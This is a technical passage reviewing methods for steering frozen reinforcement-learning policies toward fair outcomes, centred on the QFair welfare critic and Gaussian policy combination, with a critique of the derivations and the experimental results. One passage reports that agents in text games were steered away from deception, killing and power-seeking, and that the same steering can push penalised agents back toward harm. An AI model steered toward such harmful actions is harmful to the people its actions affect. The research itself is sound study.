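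These figures show that PREFINE reduces safety costs, but they are not evidence about fairness. An observer can judge whether a single trajectory is safe, but welfare of expected returns depends on the average over many trajectories. If a regulator marked every sharing episode as preferred and every concentrating episode as not preferred, PREFINE would push the dispatcher towards always sharing and away from the fairer mixture of the two. PREFINE is better suited to expected welfare, which averages the welfare of individual episodes.

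### The price of fairness

Even a perfectly trained fair policy usually produces a smaller total return. The price of fairness is the total return that stakeholders lose when a policy maximises welfare instead of the sum. The dispatcher's best mixture lowers the total from 10 to 9.09, a loss of 9.1%, and raises the second district's average from 0 to 4.55. The price of fairness is zero in the compromise problem from Cousins and colleagues, where the action that is fairest to both stakeholders also has the highest total.

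GGF's weights limit how high the price can go. If no return is negative, the GGF score of a policy is at least the smallest weight times its total, and at most its total divided by the number of stakeholders n. The policy that maximises GGF must score at least as high as the one that maximises the sum, so

fair total ≥ n × smallest weight × maximum total

With two districts and weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the fair policy keeps at least two-thirds of the maximum total. With 16 computers and weights that each halve the one before, the smallest weight is 1/65,535, and the guarantee falls to 0.02% of the maximum. A loss that large is possible only if the alternatives are very unfavourable, but an operator should calculate this guarantee before agreeing to a set of weights.

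Few measurements exist of how much performance is lost by making a policy fairer. Siddique and colleagues call the loss in their traffic experiment "limited", based on a graph of average waiting times, but give no percentage. In the Eutopia lending simulation, the lender that aimed for equal wealth gave up about a third of its profit. Such figures can combine the loss that fairness requires with the loss from imperfect training. For example, if a fine-tuned dispatcher averaged (4, 4.5), its total would be 8.5, a loss of 1.5 units. Even the best mixture would lose 0.91 units, but better training could recover the other 0.59.

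Steering a frozen policy avoids retraining it but requires training the welfare critic. A steered dispatcher that reaches the 1/11 mixture still loses the same 0.91 units per episode. Training happens once, but this loss recurs in every episode, adding up to about 330 units a year at one episode a day.

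## How can a frozen policy be steered toward fairness while it acts?

Siddique and colleagues (2026) steer a frozen policy with a welfare critic called QFair. At each step, the critic scores every available action by its expected contribution to welfare, and the system makes high-scoring actions more likely.

The idea comes from language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and developers can shift those probabilities towards tokens that a second model scores highly. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) uses this approach to maximise a main objective while keeping other objectives above set thresholds, similar to guaranteeing each district a minimum. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* applies policy shaping to trained decision-making agents to trade reward against ethical behaviour. Siddique and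 colleagues give two reasons why steering a policy towards fairness is harder than steering text. Feedback on text arrives quickly, but the fairness of a policy depends on a whole episode. A standard policy also sees only the current state, whereas a language model keeps the text so far in its context.

### What the method needs

QFair requires a finite set of actions and makes three assumptions:

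- The operator can read the frozen policy's action probabilities or action-values.
- The system can observe the vector reward after deployment.
- There is an offline phase in which the critic learns from records of the base policy, with some random actions mixed in.

Observing the vector reward after deployment is the most demanding of these requirements. An ordinary policy doesn't need rewards after training, but Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out that a policy that depends on past rewards needs them for as long as it runs. Rewards are easy to provide in a video game. A robot trained with rewards from motion-capture sensors would have to keep those sensors, and if they failed, it could no longer follow its policy, even if its cameras still worked.

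An engineer could train a model to predict the rewards instead, but Vamplew and Foale give an example where this goes wrong. Welfare in the example is the lower of two stakeholders' returns in each episode. The first action yields (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, and the policy then chooses which stakeholder gets another 4. If the policy observes the first reward, it can give the second to the stakeholder who got nothing, so the minimum is always 4. A reward model would predict the average, (2, 2), in both cases, so the policy would choose correctly only half the time and the minimum would average 2. A different first action leads to (3, 3) every time, so it is the better choice when rewards are hidden. An engineer who expects to rely on predicted rewards after deployment should therefore train with them too.

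The offline phase also needs more than old logs. Siddique and colleagues write that their method requires no "welfare-driven environment interaction", but someone still has to run the base policy with random actions, which affect real people if there is no simulator.

### Rewarding each step for the welfare it adds

A simple way to give the critic a reward to learn from is to apply the welfare function to each step's reward vector and add up the results. *It's a matter of timescale* recommends this when each moment matters on its own, for example to avoid dangerous combinations. The sum is misleading when fairness concerns the whole episode. Suppose the districts receive (10, 0) on one day and (0, 10) on the next. GGF with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 scores each day at 3.33, for a sum of 6.67, but the districts' total rewards of (10, 10) score 10.

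QFair instead keeps a running return vector R, which starts at zero and grows by the reward vector r at each step. The critic's input is the pair (s, R), so its scores can depend on what each stakeholder has already received. The reward for a step is the welfare that the step adds:

r̃ = W(R + r) − W(R)

In the two-day example, welfare rises from 0 to 3.33 on the first day and from 3.33 to 10 on the second. The rewards are 3.33 and 6.67, which add up to 10. The sum always equals the final welfare, because the welfare at the end of one step is also the welfare at the start of the next:

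[W(R₁) − W(R₀)] + [W(R₂) − W(R₁)] + … + [W(R_T) − W(R_T₋₁)] = W(R_T) − W(R₀)

This is a telescoping sum, so every term cancels except the first and last. The first is zero because GGF is zero when all returns are zero, which leaves the GGF of the final return vector. Fairness over an episode is therefore an ordinary sum of scalar rewards, which standard reinforcement learning can handle.

*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reward but adds the time step to the state. The time step matters when episodes have a fixed length. An agent five steps from a resource should go for it if 100 steps remain but not if three remain, and its position and running totals may be the same in both cases. The main version of QFair leaves out the time step, so its critic gives both situations the same score.

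### From welfare scores to probabilities

Let Q(a) be the welfare score of action a: the expected sum of these rewards if the system takes a now and the base policy makes every later choice. The new probabilities π′ should favour high scores but stay close to the base probabilities π, because the base policy has skills worth keeping. In each state, the method therefore maximises

Σ π′(a) Q(a) − β Σ π′(a) log[π′(a)/π(a)]

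The second sum is the KL divergence between the new and old policies, and β sets the price of moving away from the old one. Setting the derivative for each action to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1, gives

log π′(a) = log π(a) + Q(a)/β + constant

Taking exponentials and writing λ for 1/β gives the steering rule:

π′(a) = π(a) exp(λQ(a)) / Σ_b π(b) exp(λQ(b))

The update multiplies each base probability by exp(λ × welfare score), then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. At λ = 0, the result is the base policy. Siddique and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of update is a foundational result in reinforcement learning. Their contribution is to apply it to the welfare of whole episodes.

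Suppose the dispatcher's base policy shares with probability 0.01. Sharing scores 4.33 and concentrating scores 3.33, a gap of 1. At λ = 5, the relative weights are 0.01 × e⁵ = 1.48 for sharing and 0.99 for concentrating, so the new probability of sharing is 1.48/2.47 = 0.60. That probability is 0.027 at λ = 1, 0.91 at λ = 6.9 and 0.996 at λ = 10.

An action with zero base probability stays at zero for every λ, and the rule never removes an action at any finite λ. For finite λ, it therefore preserves the support, the set of actions with probability above zero.

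A tiny base probability of sharing is much easier to work with than zero, because the required λ grows only logarithmically as that probability shrinks. To reach the fairest mixture, which shares ten times out of eleven, λ must be 6.9 if the base probability is 1 in 100, 11.5 if it is 1 in 10,000, and 16.1 if it is 1 in a million. But a large λ also magnifies the critic's errors. At λ = 11.5, overestimating the gap by 0.2 multiplies the odds of sharing by 10.

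The rule is optimal only for an approximation of the real problem. The true gain in welfare depends on the states the steered policy will visit, but the derivation uses the states the base policy visits. The two sets of states are similar when the policies are similar. For the dispatcher, moving from 1% sharing to the fairest mixture gives a KL divergence of 3.9, close to the 4.6 for always sharing. A change this large does no harm when each episode has one decision, but in a long episode it could lead to states that the base policy almost never reaches.

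The scores have a related limitation, because they reflect what would happen if the base policy made all the later choices. Suppose an episode lasts two days and the base policy almost always concentrates. If the dispatcher shares on the first day and concentrates on the second, the totals are (14, 5), which score 8.00. Concentrating twice scores 6.67, so the critic gives sharing an advantage of 1.33 on the first day. But if steering will make the dispatcher share on the second day, the advantage is only 0.67, because sharing twice scores 8.67 and sharing once scores 8.00. The rule makes one round of improvement to the base policy and does not find the best policy overall.

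### Training the critic and choosing actions

Training has four steps:

1. Run the base policy, replacing a small fraction of its choices with random actions. The settings for the DQN experiments give this fraction as 10%.
2. For each step, record the state, the running totals, the action, the welfare added, and the next state and totals.
3. Give the critic a target for each record: the welfare added at that step plus the critic's own average score for the next state. The average weights each action by how often the data-collecting policy would take it.
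4. Adjust the critic to bring its scores closer to the targets, repeat over the whole dataset many times, and freeze the result.

Methods that take the highest score over the next actions tend to select overestimates, and averaging over those actions avoids this bias. Averaging also means the critic evaluates the policy that collected the data, including its random actions, as a stand-in for the base policy.

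Once the critic is ready, the system does the following in each episode:

1. Set the running totals to zero.
2. Get a signal for each action from the base policy and a welfare score for each action from the critic.
3. Rescale the welfare scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the actions.
4. Add λ times the rescaled score to the base signal, then apply a softmax, which takes the exponential of each result and divides by their total.
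5. Take the most probable action or draw one at random from the new probabilities.
6. Observe the reward vector, add it to the running totals, and return to step 2.

The critic is larger than the networks it steers, although Siddique and colleagues call it lightweight. It has three layers of 256 units, while the PPO and A2C policies have two layers of 128 and DQN has two of 64. It trains for 500,000 steps, half as many as the base policies.

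The training target departs from the theory in one respect. It multiplies the next state's score by the discount factor γ, but the rewards telescope only if the sum is undiscounted. Siddique and colleagues extend the theorem to discounted problems by putting the discount inside the running totals, and the target then applies it again. At γ = 0.95, a welfare gain 50 steps ahead would count for 8% of its value, on top of any discount in the totals, which weakens the incentive to help someone later in the episode. Setting γ to 1 in the target would remove this extra discount.

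Only λ can be changed without training, and a new welfare function requires a new critic. The stored data remain usable because the difference between consecutive running totals shows what each stakeholder received. An engineer has to recompute the welfare added at every step and retrain the critic. If the regulator changed the weights from 2/3 and 1/3 to 0.55 and 0.45, the dispatcher's score gap would change from 1 to −0.05, and the old critic would steer in the wrong direction.

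### The stated goal and the proven one

The summed rewards average out to expected welfare, but the stated goal of Siddique and colleagues is the welfare of expected returns, and their theorem treats the two as equivalent. Steering the dispatcher shows how they come apart:

| λ | Probability of sharing | Welfare of expected returns | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 3.35 | 3.34 |
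| 1 | 0.027 | 3.37 | 3.36 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 4.13 | 3.93 |
| 6.9 | 0.91 | 4.55 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0.996 | 4.34 | 4.33 |

Expected welfare keeps rising with λ, but the stated goal peaks at λ = 6.9 and then falls. Going from the fairest mixture to always sharing lowers the stated goal by 0.21 but raises the summed rewards by 0.09. This contradicts Siddique and colleagues' further claim that any gain in the stated goal equals the gain in summed rewards.

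An operator can still reach the peak by trying several values of λ and measuring average returns. The critic's scores alone do not show where to stop, because more sharing stops helping the stated goal once the first district becomes the worse-off one. Kim, Suh and colleagues explain that an action's contribution to this goal depends on the policy's overall expected returns, so local information is not enough to judge it. Their method optimises how often a policy takes each action across all states at once, but it trains a new policy from stored data instead of steering an existing one.

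How much this gap matters depends on how many episodes people judge together. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) proved that optimising a policy for infinitely many episodes but judging it on n of them causes a loss at most proportional to 1/√n. In the dispatcher example, suppose a regulator averages each district's returns over n days and then applies GGF. The fairest mixture scores 4.24 on average if n is 1, 4.43 if n is 11 and 4.52 if n is 365. The policy of always sharing scores 4.33 for every n, so the mixture does better on average when n is at least 5.

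### Does a fair policy need to remember the past?

Siddique and colleagues add running totals to the critic's input because, they argue, the best policy for welfare generally depends on past rewards. Their two-history example supports this for expected welfare. For the welfare of expected returns, however, their 2020 lemma shows that the policy doesn't need memory when rewards are discounted or averaged over the long run. In episodes of fixed length, the policy may also need to know the time step, but not the past rewards.

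*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by three of the same researchers, makes a similar case for memory. It claims that some history-dependent policy achieves higher welfare than any memoryless one, but the inequality it states is only "at least as high", which is true of any problem because a policy with memory can ignore it. In the paper's example, an agent has already collected (10, 0) and can now add (0, 10) or (5, 5). With a weight of 0.8 on the lower total and 0.2 on the higher, the first choice scores 10 and the second 7. Counting only future rewards would give 2 and 5, so the agent would choose wrongly. This shows that training should take past rewards into account. But if every episode reaches this state with (10, 0), a policy can learn to choose (0, 10) there without memory.

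Memory does help make each episode fair. Suppose an episode lasts 11 days. A dispatcher that keeps running totals can concentrate once and share ten times, so the districts finish with (50, 50) every time and GGF is 50. A memoryless dispatcher that concentrates with probability 1/11 each day also averages (50, 50), so it does equally well on the stated goal. But it sometimes concentrates twice or not at all, so its expected welfare is 48.7.

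With exact scores and a large λ, QFair would find the balanced plan. On each of the first ten days, sharing has an advantage of about 1.3. On the last day the totals are (40, 50), and concentrating gives 50 while sharing gives 47.7. Here, optimising expected welfare also gives the best result for the stated goal, so the error in the theorem may matter little when episodes are long enough to balance out.

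Exact scores are harder to get. If the dispatcher that collects the data makes 10% of its choices at random, it shares on about 6% of days. It would share ten days in a row about once in two trillion episodes, so the critic would have to extrapolate the scores for totals like (40, 50) from very different totals.

### A floor that the least fair policy also meets

Siddique and colleagues also prove a "welfare floor", which they use to argue that a good base policy is a good starting point. If w_N is the smallest GGF weight, then

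GGF of expected returns ≥ w_N × expected total

The proof replaces every weight with the smallest one. This leaves the score unchanged only if every return that had a larger weight is zero, so one stakeholder receives everything. The dispatcher that always concentrates has a total return of 10, and the smallest weight is 1/3, so its floor is 3.33, exactly its GGF score. The floor is therefore the score of the least fair way to divide a given total. The PPO policy that harvested almost nothing but one crop scores almost exactly at its floor.

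A larger total raises the floor, the lowest score a policy could have. But the floor doesn't indicate whether steering can improve the division, because that depends on which actions the base policy might still take.

The proof also requires nonnegative returns, a condition the paper does not state. If one stakeholder's return is −3 and the other's is 5, the total is 2 and the floor is 0.67, but GGF is 2/3 × (−3) + 1/3 × 5 = −0.33. The bound could therefore fail when rewards include penalties, such as for fuel use or waiting time.

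### Does the implementation follow the derived rule?

The derived rule multiplies base probabilities by exponentials. The implementation adds the welfare scores to a base signal and applies a softmax. The two have the same form only if the base signal is the logarithm of the base probabilities, give or take a constant. Siddique and colleagues describe it only as the "base policy signal", and the choice makes a large difference even with steering turned off:

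| Base signal | Concentrate | Share | Probability of sharing at λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | −0.01 | −4.61 | 1% |
| Probabilities | 0.99 | 0.01 | 27% |
| DQN action-values | 10 | 9 | 27% |

For PPO and A2C, the natural signal is the network's raw output before its own softmax. That output differs from the log-probabilities only by a constant, so the rule holds. Using the probabilities instead would make the dispatcher share 27% of the time before any steering, and would allow it to choose actions whose base probability is zero.

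DQN cannot match the derived rule exactly because, outside training, it always takes the action with the highest value. Every other action has a probability of zero, so the rule could never choose it. Putting the action-values into a softmax replaces the original policy with a more random one that steering can change. How random it is depends on the units of reward, as with an entropy bonus.

Rescaling the welfare scores also departs from the derived rule, which applies the same λ to the original scores in every state. With two actions, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation always turns the scores into 1 and −1. The gap becomes 2 whether it was originally 1 or 0.001, so the system steers just as hard over a trivial difference as over a large one. If the critic's scores differ only because of estimation error, rescaling amplifies that error. It does keep the scores from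 overwhelming the base signal when rewards are large. For the dispatcher, rescaling lowers the λ that produces the fairest mixture from 6.9 to 3.45. The appendix lists λ among the settings in its tables, but the tables give no value for it.

The policy keeps the mixture only if it draws its action at random instead of taking the most probable one. With the original gap of 1, a dispatcher that takes the most probable action always concentrates when λ is below 4.6 and always shares when λ is above 4.6. No value of λ gives it the 1/11 mixture, and the gradual trade-off in the table of λ values becomes a single jump.

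### Steering continuous actions

Some policies choose a number, such as the percentage of vehicles to send to the second district, instead of picking from a list. Their output is often a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean and a variance. Hossain and colleagues steer such a policy by combining it with a second Gaussian that represents the new goal. If π₀ is the base policy and ρ is the second distribution, the new policy is proportional to

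π₀^α × ρ^(1−α)

Here α lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller α means stronger steering. The product of two Gaussians is also proportional to a Gaussian. Its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance, is a weighted average of the two precisions:

1/σ² = α/σ₀² + (1 − α)/σ₁²

Its mean is an average of the two means, weighted by precision:

μ = σ² × [αμ₀/σ₀² + (1 − α)μ₁/σ₁²]

Suppose the base policy sends 10% of vehicles to the second district, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the fairness distribution has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 points. At α = 0.5, the formula gives 18%, compared with 30% for a plain average of the means, because the base policy's distribution is narrower and so has four times the precision. At α = 0.1, the result is 38%. A base policy with little variation is therefore hard to steer, as is a discrete policy that rarely takes the fair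 action.

This is closely related to QFair's rule. If ρ is proportional to exp(welfare score), penalising the KL divergence from the base policy gives QFair's formula with λ = 1/β. Hossain and colleagues show that, for Gaussians, this KL-penalised policy has the same mean as the product when β = α/(1 − α). The product has a larger variance, so the two policies act identically if the system always uses the mean but differ if it samples its actions. In 5,000 recorded states per environment, the computed means agreed to within rounding error.

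The Gaussian form needs a second distribution, which Hossain and colleagues get from a separately trained network. That network takes the goal as an input, so an operator can change the weights on speed, energy use and staying upright without retraining it. Those goals are weighted sums, whereas a version for GGF would also need information about which stakeholder is worst off, for example from running totals.

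Another method uses the slope of a critic's score. If the score changes by g for each unit of the action, multiplying the base Gaussian by exp(λ × score) moves its mean by λσ₀²g and leaves its variance unchanged. A linear score has no peak, so a larger λ always moves the action further, whereas the mean of a product of two Gaussians stays between their original means. Hossain and colleagues tested a step of this kind, and it pushed simulated robots away from their training data.

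Preserving the base policy's support offers little protection when that policy is Gaussian, because a Gaussian gives every action a positive density and so never completely rules one out. Hossain and colleagues therefore limit their claim about preserving support to finite sets of actions. If a dispatcher must never send more than 60% of its vehicles to one district, the operator has to enforce that limit separately.

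## How well does steering a frozen policy work, and where does it fail?

Siddique and colleagues tested QFair in three simulated problems. It made returns more equal than the base policy did in all three, but in two of them the worst-off stakeholder still received almost nothing. Experiments on steering robots and game-playing agents help explain that result, and some of those agents failed much worse.

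### Three simulated tests

The researchers tested QFair on three problems. For each of DQN, A2C and PPO, they compared a base policy trained on the sum of the rewards, the same policy steered by QFair, and a policy trained from scratch to maximise GGF. Species Conservation (20 random seeds) is the sea otter and abalone problem from the 2020 experiments on GGF training, with two stakeholders and five actions. Four-Room (10 seeds) is the maze with three kinds of resource, one of which gives a reward only some of the time. Harvest-Regrow (5 seeds) is the grid with four crops. Melons give a high reward but regrow slowly, wheat gives a low reward but regrows quickly, and berry yields are random.

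The table shows average results for Four-Room and Harvest-Regrow. Each cell lists results for the base, steered and GGF-trained policies, in that order.

| Problem and algorithm | Total return | CV | Worst-off return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest-Regrow, PPO | 700 / 804 / 483 | 1.00 / 0.88 / 0.28 | 0.01 / 0.03 / 52.12 |
| Harvest-Regrow, A2C | 600 / 695 / 614 | 1.00 / 0.92 / 1.00 | 0.01 / 0.02 / 0.00 |
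| Harvest-Regrow, DQN | 530 / 639 / 619 | 0.95 / 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.09 / 0.22 / 0.05 |
| Four-Room, PPO | 290 / 296 / 280 | 0.87 / 0.64 / 0.29 | 0.03 / 0.22 / 57.05 |
| Four-Room, A2C | 281 / 269 / 257 | 0.66 / 0.57 / 0.51 | 0.18 / 0.33 / 2.79 |
| Four-Room, DQN | 286 / 287 / 286 | 0.75 / 0.58 / 0.67 | 0.31 / 0.25 / 0.24 |

These CVs are on an unusual scale. The base PPO policy in Harvest-Regrow got nearly all its return from one of four crops, which should give a plain CV of 1.73, or 2 with the n − 1 formula from Reuel and Ma, but the table lists 1.00. Dividing the plain CV by √(n − 1) roughly reproduces the figures in both problems, so a value of 1 appears to mean that one stakeholder gets everything, regardless of the number of stakeholders. The rescaling doesn't affect comparisons within a problem, but it makes the CVs look lower than those in other papers. The dispatcher that always concentrates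 would have a CV of 1.00 on this scale instead of 1.41.

### Gains that missed the worst-off

Steering raised the PPO policy's total in Harvest-Regrow by 104. About 23 of this went to the crop it already harvested most, 80 to the two middle crops, and 0.02 to the crop it harvested least. The top crop's share of the total fell from nearly 100% to 90%, which was enough to lower the CV. None of the six steered policies in the table gave its worst-off stakeholder more than 0.33.

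The same thing happened in Four-Room, where steering PPO moved return from the most-collected resource to the middle one. With GGF weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, the average returns score about 45 for the base policy, 55 for the steered policy and 75 for the GGF-trained policy. Splitting a total return of 290 equally between two resources and ignoring the third would score 62. Steering therefore achieved more than half of the improvement possible without collecting the third resource, but only a third of the improvement from GGF training.

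A fairer result was possible in both problems, since GGF-trained PPO gave the worst-off stakeholder 52 in one and 57 in the other. The more likely cause is that QFair's critic scores each action as if the base policy made every later choice. If a neglected crop is five moves away, a first move towards it gets a low score, because the base policy would probably turn back on the next move. The critic also had few records of that crop to learn from. Siddique and colleagues did not test either explanation.

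Species Conservation is easier in both respects, and steering worked best there. The steered policies had the lowest CV and the highest minimum populations of all the methods, with competitive totals. Their welfare was often comparable to that of the GGF-trained policies and sometimes higher. A single action can help the species that is doing worse, without a long detour. This result also used the most seeds, although the researchers published it only as graphs.

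### Why the total went up

In Harvest-Regrow, steering raised the total by 15% for PPO, 16% for A2C and 21% for DQN, so none of the three base policies had reached the highest possible total.

The policies may not have trained for long enough, or they may have learned to be short-sighted. Their discount factor in Harvest-Regrow was 0.95, which makes a reward 20 steps away count for 36% of its value. A policy trained this way might harvest too soon when waiting for a crop to regrow would pay more. In Four-Room, where the discount factor was 0.99, steering changed the totals by less than 5% in either direction. This fits the short-sightedness explanation but doesn't prove it, since the two problems differ in many other ways.

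Siddique and colleagues take the higher total returns as a sign that steering improves fairness without sacrificing efficiency. However, GGF rises whenever any stakeholder's return rises, so a critic trained on GGF can also correct ordinary mistakes in the base policy. Steering the same policies with a critic trained on the plain sum of returns would separate the effect of correcting mistakes from that of improving fairness. If that raised the total just as much, the extra return would come from fixing a weak policy, and a base policy without such weaknesses would have to give up some total return to become fairer, as is usual.

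### Steering compared with training for fairness

The steered policy had a higher total than the GGF-trained policy in all six comparisons in the table, but a lower CV in only two. One was A2C in Harvest-Regrow, where GGF training had clearly failed. The GGF-trained policy still took nearly everything from one crop, so steering had a lower CV even at 0.92. The other was DQN in Four-Room, where the CV was 0.58 with steering and 0.67 with GGF training, but the worst-off resource received about the same under both methods.

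Siddique and colleagues' table shows that in Harvest-Regrow, PPO and DQN had higher inequality when steered than when trained on GGF, although they write that steering kept it lower. The difference is large for PPO, which had a CV of 0.88 when steered and 0.28 when trained on GGF.

The comparison may also be unfair to GGF training. The researchers tuned the base policies' settings automatically, but took the GGF-trained policies' settings from the 2020 work, which did not include Four-Room or Harvest-Regrow. Better settings might have prevented the A2C failure. Some averages are also unreliable. In Four-Room, the worst-off resource averaged 2.79 under GGF-trained A2C, with a standard deviation of 10.74, so a few good runs probably account for most of that average.

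Species Conservation was part of the 2020 work, so steering's success there is harder to attribute to poor settings. That success is the best evidence that steering can match training for fairness.

The experiments use GGF throughout and give one result for each steered policy. They therefore don't show how much total return drops with each increase in steering strength, or how well the system adapts when the preference changes after deployment, such as when a regulator changes the weights.

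### What the critic costs

Training the critic takes 500,000 steps, half the 1,000,000 used to train each base policy. If retraining takes as many steps as the original training, steering halves the steps needed for one new preference. Three clients with different welfare functions would need three critics, which would take 1.5 million steps to train.

In Harvest-Regrow, if the agent's position takes two inputs, the critic has about 135,000 parameters, compared with about 18,000 for the PPO network that chooses actions and about 5,000 for the DQN network. The system must run both the critic and the policy at every decision, which any modern computer can do easily. Siddique and colleagues give no running times for training, so the time saved is unknown.

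Measurement and testing are probably a larger burden than computation. The operator has to keep measuring each stakeholder's reward and run trials to choose λ. The steered policy also has to be tested again because it behaves differently from the original, even though its parameters are the same. An auditor who needed 830 episodes to check a retrained dispatcher would need about as many to check a steered one.

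### Robots with new goals

The robot experiments by Hossain and colleagues cover more failures than the QFair experiments, though they don't involve fairness. Each base policy learned to imitate recorded behaviour, and the new goals changed the weights on speed, energy use and staying upright. The main method combined the policy's Gaussian with one from a guidance network. A smaller α again means stronger steering.

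The main test combined four robot and dataset pairings with three goals, giving 12 cases, and ran each method for 25 episodes per case. Steering helped in 4 cases, made no clear difference in 5 and hurt in 3. The gains were between 55 and 144 points, while the losses were 291, 878 and 2,030. All three losses occurred with the goal that emphasised speed. The base policies were already close to their top speed, and changing the robots' movements made them unstable.

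Even these results are optimistic, because Hossain and colleagues picked the best method and setting for each case after seeing the scores, while an operator has to choose in advance. The next table shows results for one fixed setting of each method.

| Method | Average score over 12 cases | Cases better than the base policy |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy, unsteered | 1,507 | n/a |
| Critic-guided steps (IQL) | 1,438 | 5 |
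| Critic-guided steps (CQL) | 1,356 | 4 |
| Combined Gaussians, α = 0.5 | 1,036 | 2 |
| Plain average of policy and guidance | 977 | 0 |
| Guidance network alone | 682 | 2 |

IQL and CQL are two ways to train a critic from recorded data. On average, the unsteered policy scored higher than every form of steering, but the speed goal dominates that average because its scores are the largest.

Choosing the steering strength from recorded data is risky too. Hossain and colleagues trained a network to estimate scores without running the robot. For a two-legged walker with the speed goal, its estimate was 13% higher for the steered policy than for the base policy, but in the simulator every steered version scored at least 2,030 points lower than the base policy. The researchers therefore base their main conclusions on the simulator. They propose a rule that sets the steering strength, α, by limiting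 the KL divergence from the base policy, and report that it usually comes close to the best setting. But they checked the rule with a learned estimator of the same kind, so it still needs testing in the simulator.

### When the guidance is wrong

Hossain and colleagues repeated the experiment with damaged guidance networks to test the effect of poor guidance. The base policy alone averaged 1,411 in these runs.

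| Guidance network | Guidance alone | Plain average | Combined Gaussians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained too briefly | 200 | 753 | 1,110 |
| Trained, then altered with random noise | 194 | 362 | 640 |
| Random, never trained | 86 | 164 | 1,500 |

Combining Gaussians was the safest method with all three networks. The researchers conclude that it stays near the base policy, but it lost more than half of the base policy's score with the noisy network, and did much better with a network that had learned nothing.

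Precision weighting may explain this, because it gives little influence to guidance with a wide spread. Suppose the base policy sends 10% of vehicles to the second district, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and faulty guidance recommends 90%. At α = 0.5, guidance with a standard deviation of 50 points raises the share only to 11%, but guidance with a standard deviation of 5 points raises it to 50%. The method therefore protects against wrong guidance mainly when that guidance is uncertain. A network damaged after it has learned something could easily give guidance that is wrong but confident.

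QFair lacks even this protection, because it rescales the critic's scores to the same spread in every state.

### Strong base policies are harder to steer

Another experiment compared weaker base policies with stronger ones, using three robots and three goals for each group. With the weaker policies, steering hurt 8 of the 9 cases at α = 0.1, but only 2 at the gentler setting of α = 0.9. With the stronger policies, gentler steering did not reduce the number of cases hurt. Hossain and colleagues write that steering hurt all nine strong-policy cases at every setting, but their table shows eight at four of the five settings and nine only at α = 0.9.

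Some policies lost nearly all of their score when steered. The walker's base policy scored 4,920, but the versions steered toward the speed goal scored between 62 and 399. The version at α = 0.9, which should have steered it the least, scored 78.

Hossain and colleagues attribute this to a limit set by the base policy's competence. A policy already near the best possible performance has little to gain from steering, and small changes can make the robot fall. The value of α may also be a misleading measure of how gentle the steering is. If the guidance has a standard deviation one tenth as large as the base policy's, its precision is 100 times as high. At α = 0.9, the base policy then has only 8% of the weight in the combined mean.

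The exceptions fit the researchers' explanation. All of them involved the hopper, a one-legged robot whose base policy scored 1,469. With the energy-saving goal, strong steering raised the score to 2,562, so the base policy had plenty of room to improve. The same may be true of Harvest-Regrow, whose base policies also fell short of the maximum.

The detailed scores for the strong policies use the robots' original reward, not the new goal, so some of the smaller losses may not be failures. For example, the best steered version of another robot, the half-cheetah, scored 7% less than its base policy with the energy-saving goal. Moving more slowly to save energy could explain that loss, but not the walker's collapse.

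A dispatcher would probably not fail this abruptly, because a robot that falls ends its episode and loses all later reward, whereas a dispatcher that shares too often loses one unit of total return each time. The risk is greater in systems such as power grids, where a bad decision has lasting effects. Hossain and colleagues suggest checking for warning signs before steering, including a base policy close to the maximum return, high sensitivity to small changes, and guidance that differs greatly from the policy. They have not yet turned these signs into a tested safety check.

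Steering can't rescue a very weak policy either, as in the ant mazes that no method solved.

### Fewer harmful actions in text games

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* describes a larger test of steering on a different kind of goal. For each of ten text-based games, the researchers trained an agent to score points. Separate classifiers estimated whether each available action involved deception, killing, stealing or another harm. At each decision, the system took a weighted average of the agent's action probabilities and probabilities based on the classifiers. Unlike QFair's rule, this method can select actions the base policy would never take.

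The table shows points as a percentage of those available. The other columns are scaled so that an agent choosing at random scores 100.

| Agent | Points | Ethical violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Base policy | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Steered, half the weight on the classifiers | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Steered, all the weight on the classifiers | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |
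| Trained with penalties for harm | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |

With half the weight on the classifiers, violations fell by 62 points, but the agent kept only about a fifth of the base policy's advantage over random play. An agent trained with penalties for harm kept nearly nine tenths of that advantage and had only slightly more violations. The researchers say their method outperforms this agent in ethical behaviour, and its total violations were lower, but an operator who also cares about the score would probably prefer the trained agent.

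Steering looks better when measured on the harm it targets. Each steered agent targeted one attribute, and the totals in the table average over those agents. Steering against killing reduced the killing score from 162 to 101 with half the weight on the classifiers, and to 50 with all the weight on them. The agent trained with penalties scored 102. But reducing one harm can increase another. Killing and deception tended to move in opposite directions, probably because lying is often the alternative to violence in these games.

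Steering reduced the score for one attribute, called fairness, from 172 to 100 and then to 90. The score counts individual actions that break a fairness rule, so it doesn't measure how benefits are divided over an episode.

Steering also worked in reverse. When the agents trained with penalties were steered towards harm, their scores for deception, killing and intended harm came close to those of the original base policies. Anyone able to steer a policy towards fairness could therefore steer it away, so an operator needs to control who can change the critic and λ.

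### Corrections from human feedback

QFair needs a separate reward for each stakeholder, which many systems don't measure. Human feedback could substitute for these rewards. *Dynamic Policy Fusion for User Alignment Without Re-Interaction* (Palattuparambil, Karimpanal and Rana, 2024) starts with 2,000 trajectories saved from the base policy's training. A person gives each trajectory one score for how well it matches their preference. A recurrent network learns to predict these scores and estimates how much each action contributed. The system then multiplies the base policy's action probabilities by those from the preference network, takes the square root and rescales the results to add up to 1.

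A fixed combination can follow the preference too much. In a navigation task, the base policy always reached its target but visited the user's preferred region only 0.09 times per episode. With a fixed combination, the agent visited the region 3.8 times per episode but reached the target in 60% of episodes, because it kept returning to the region.

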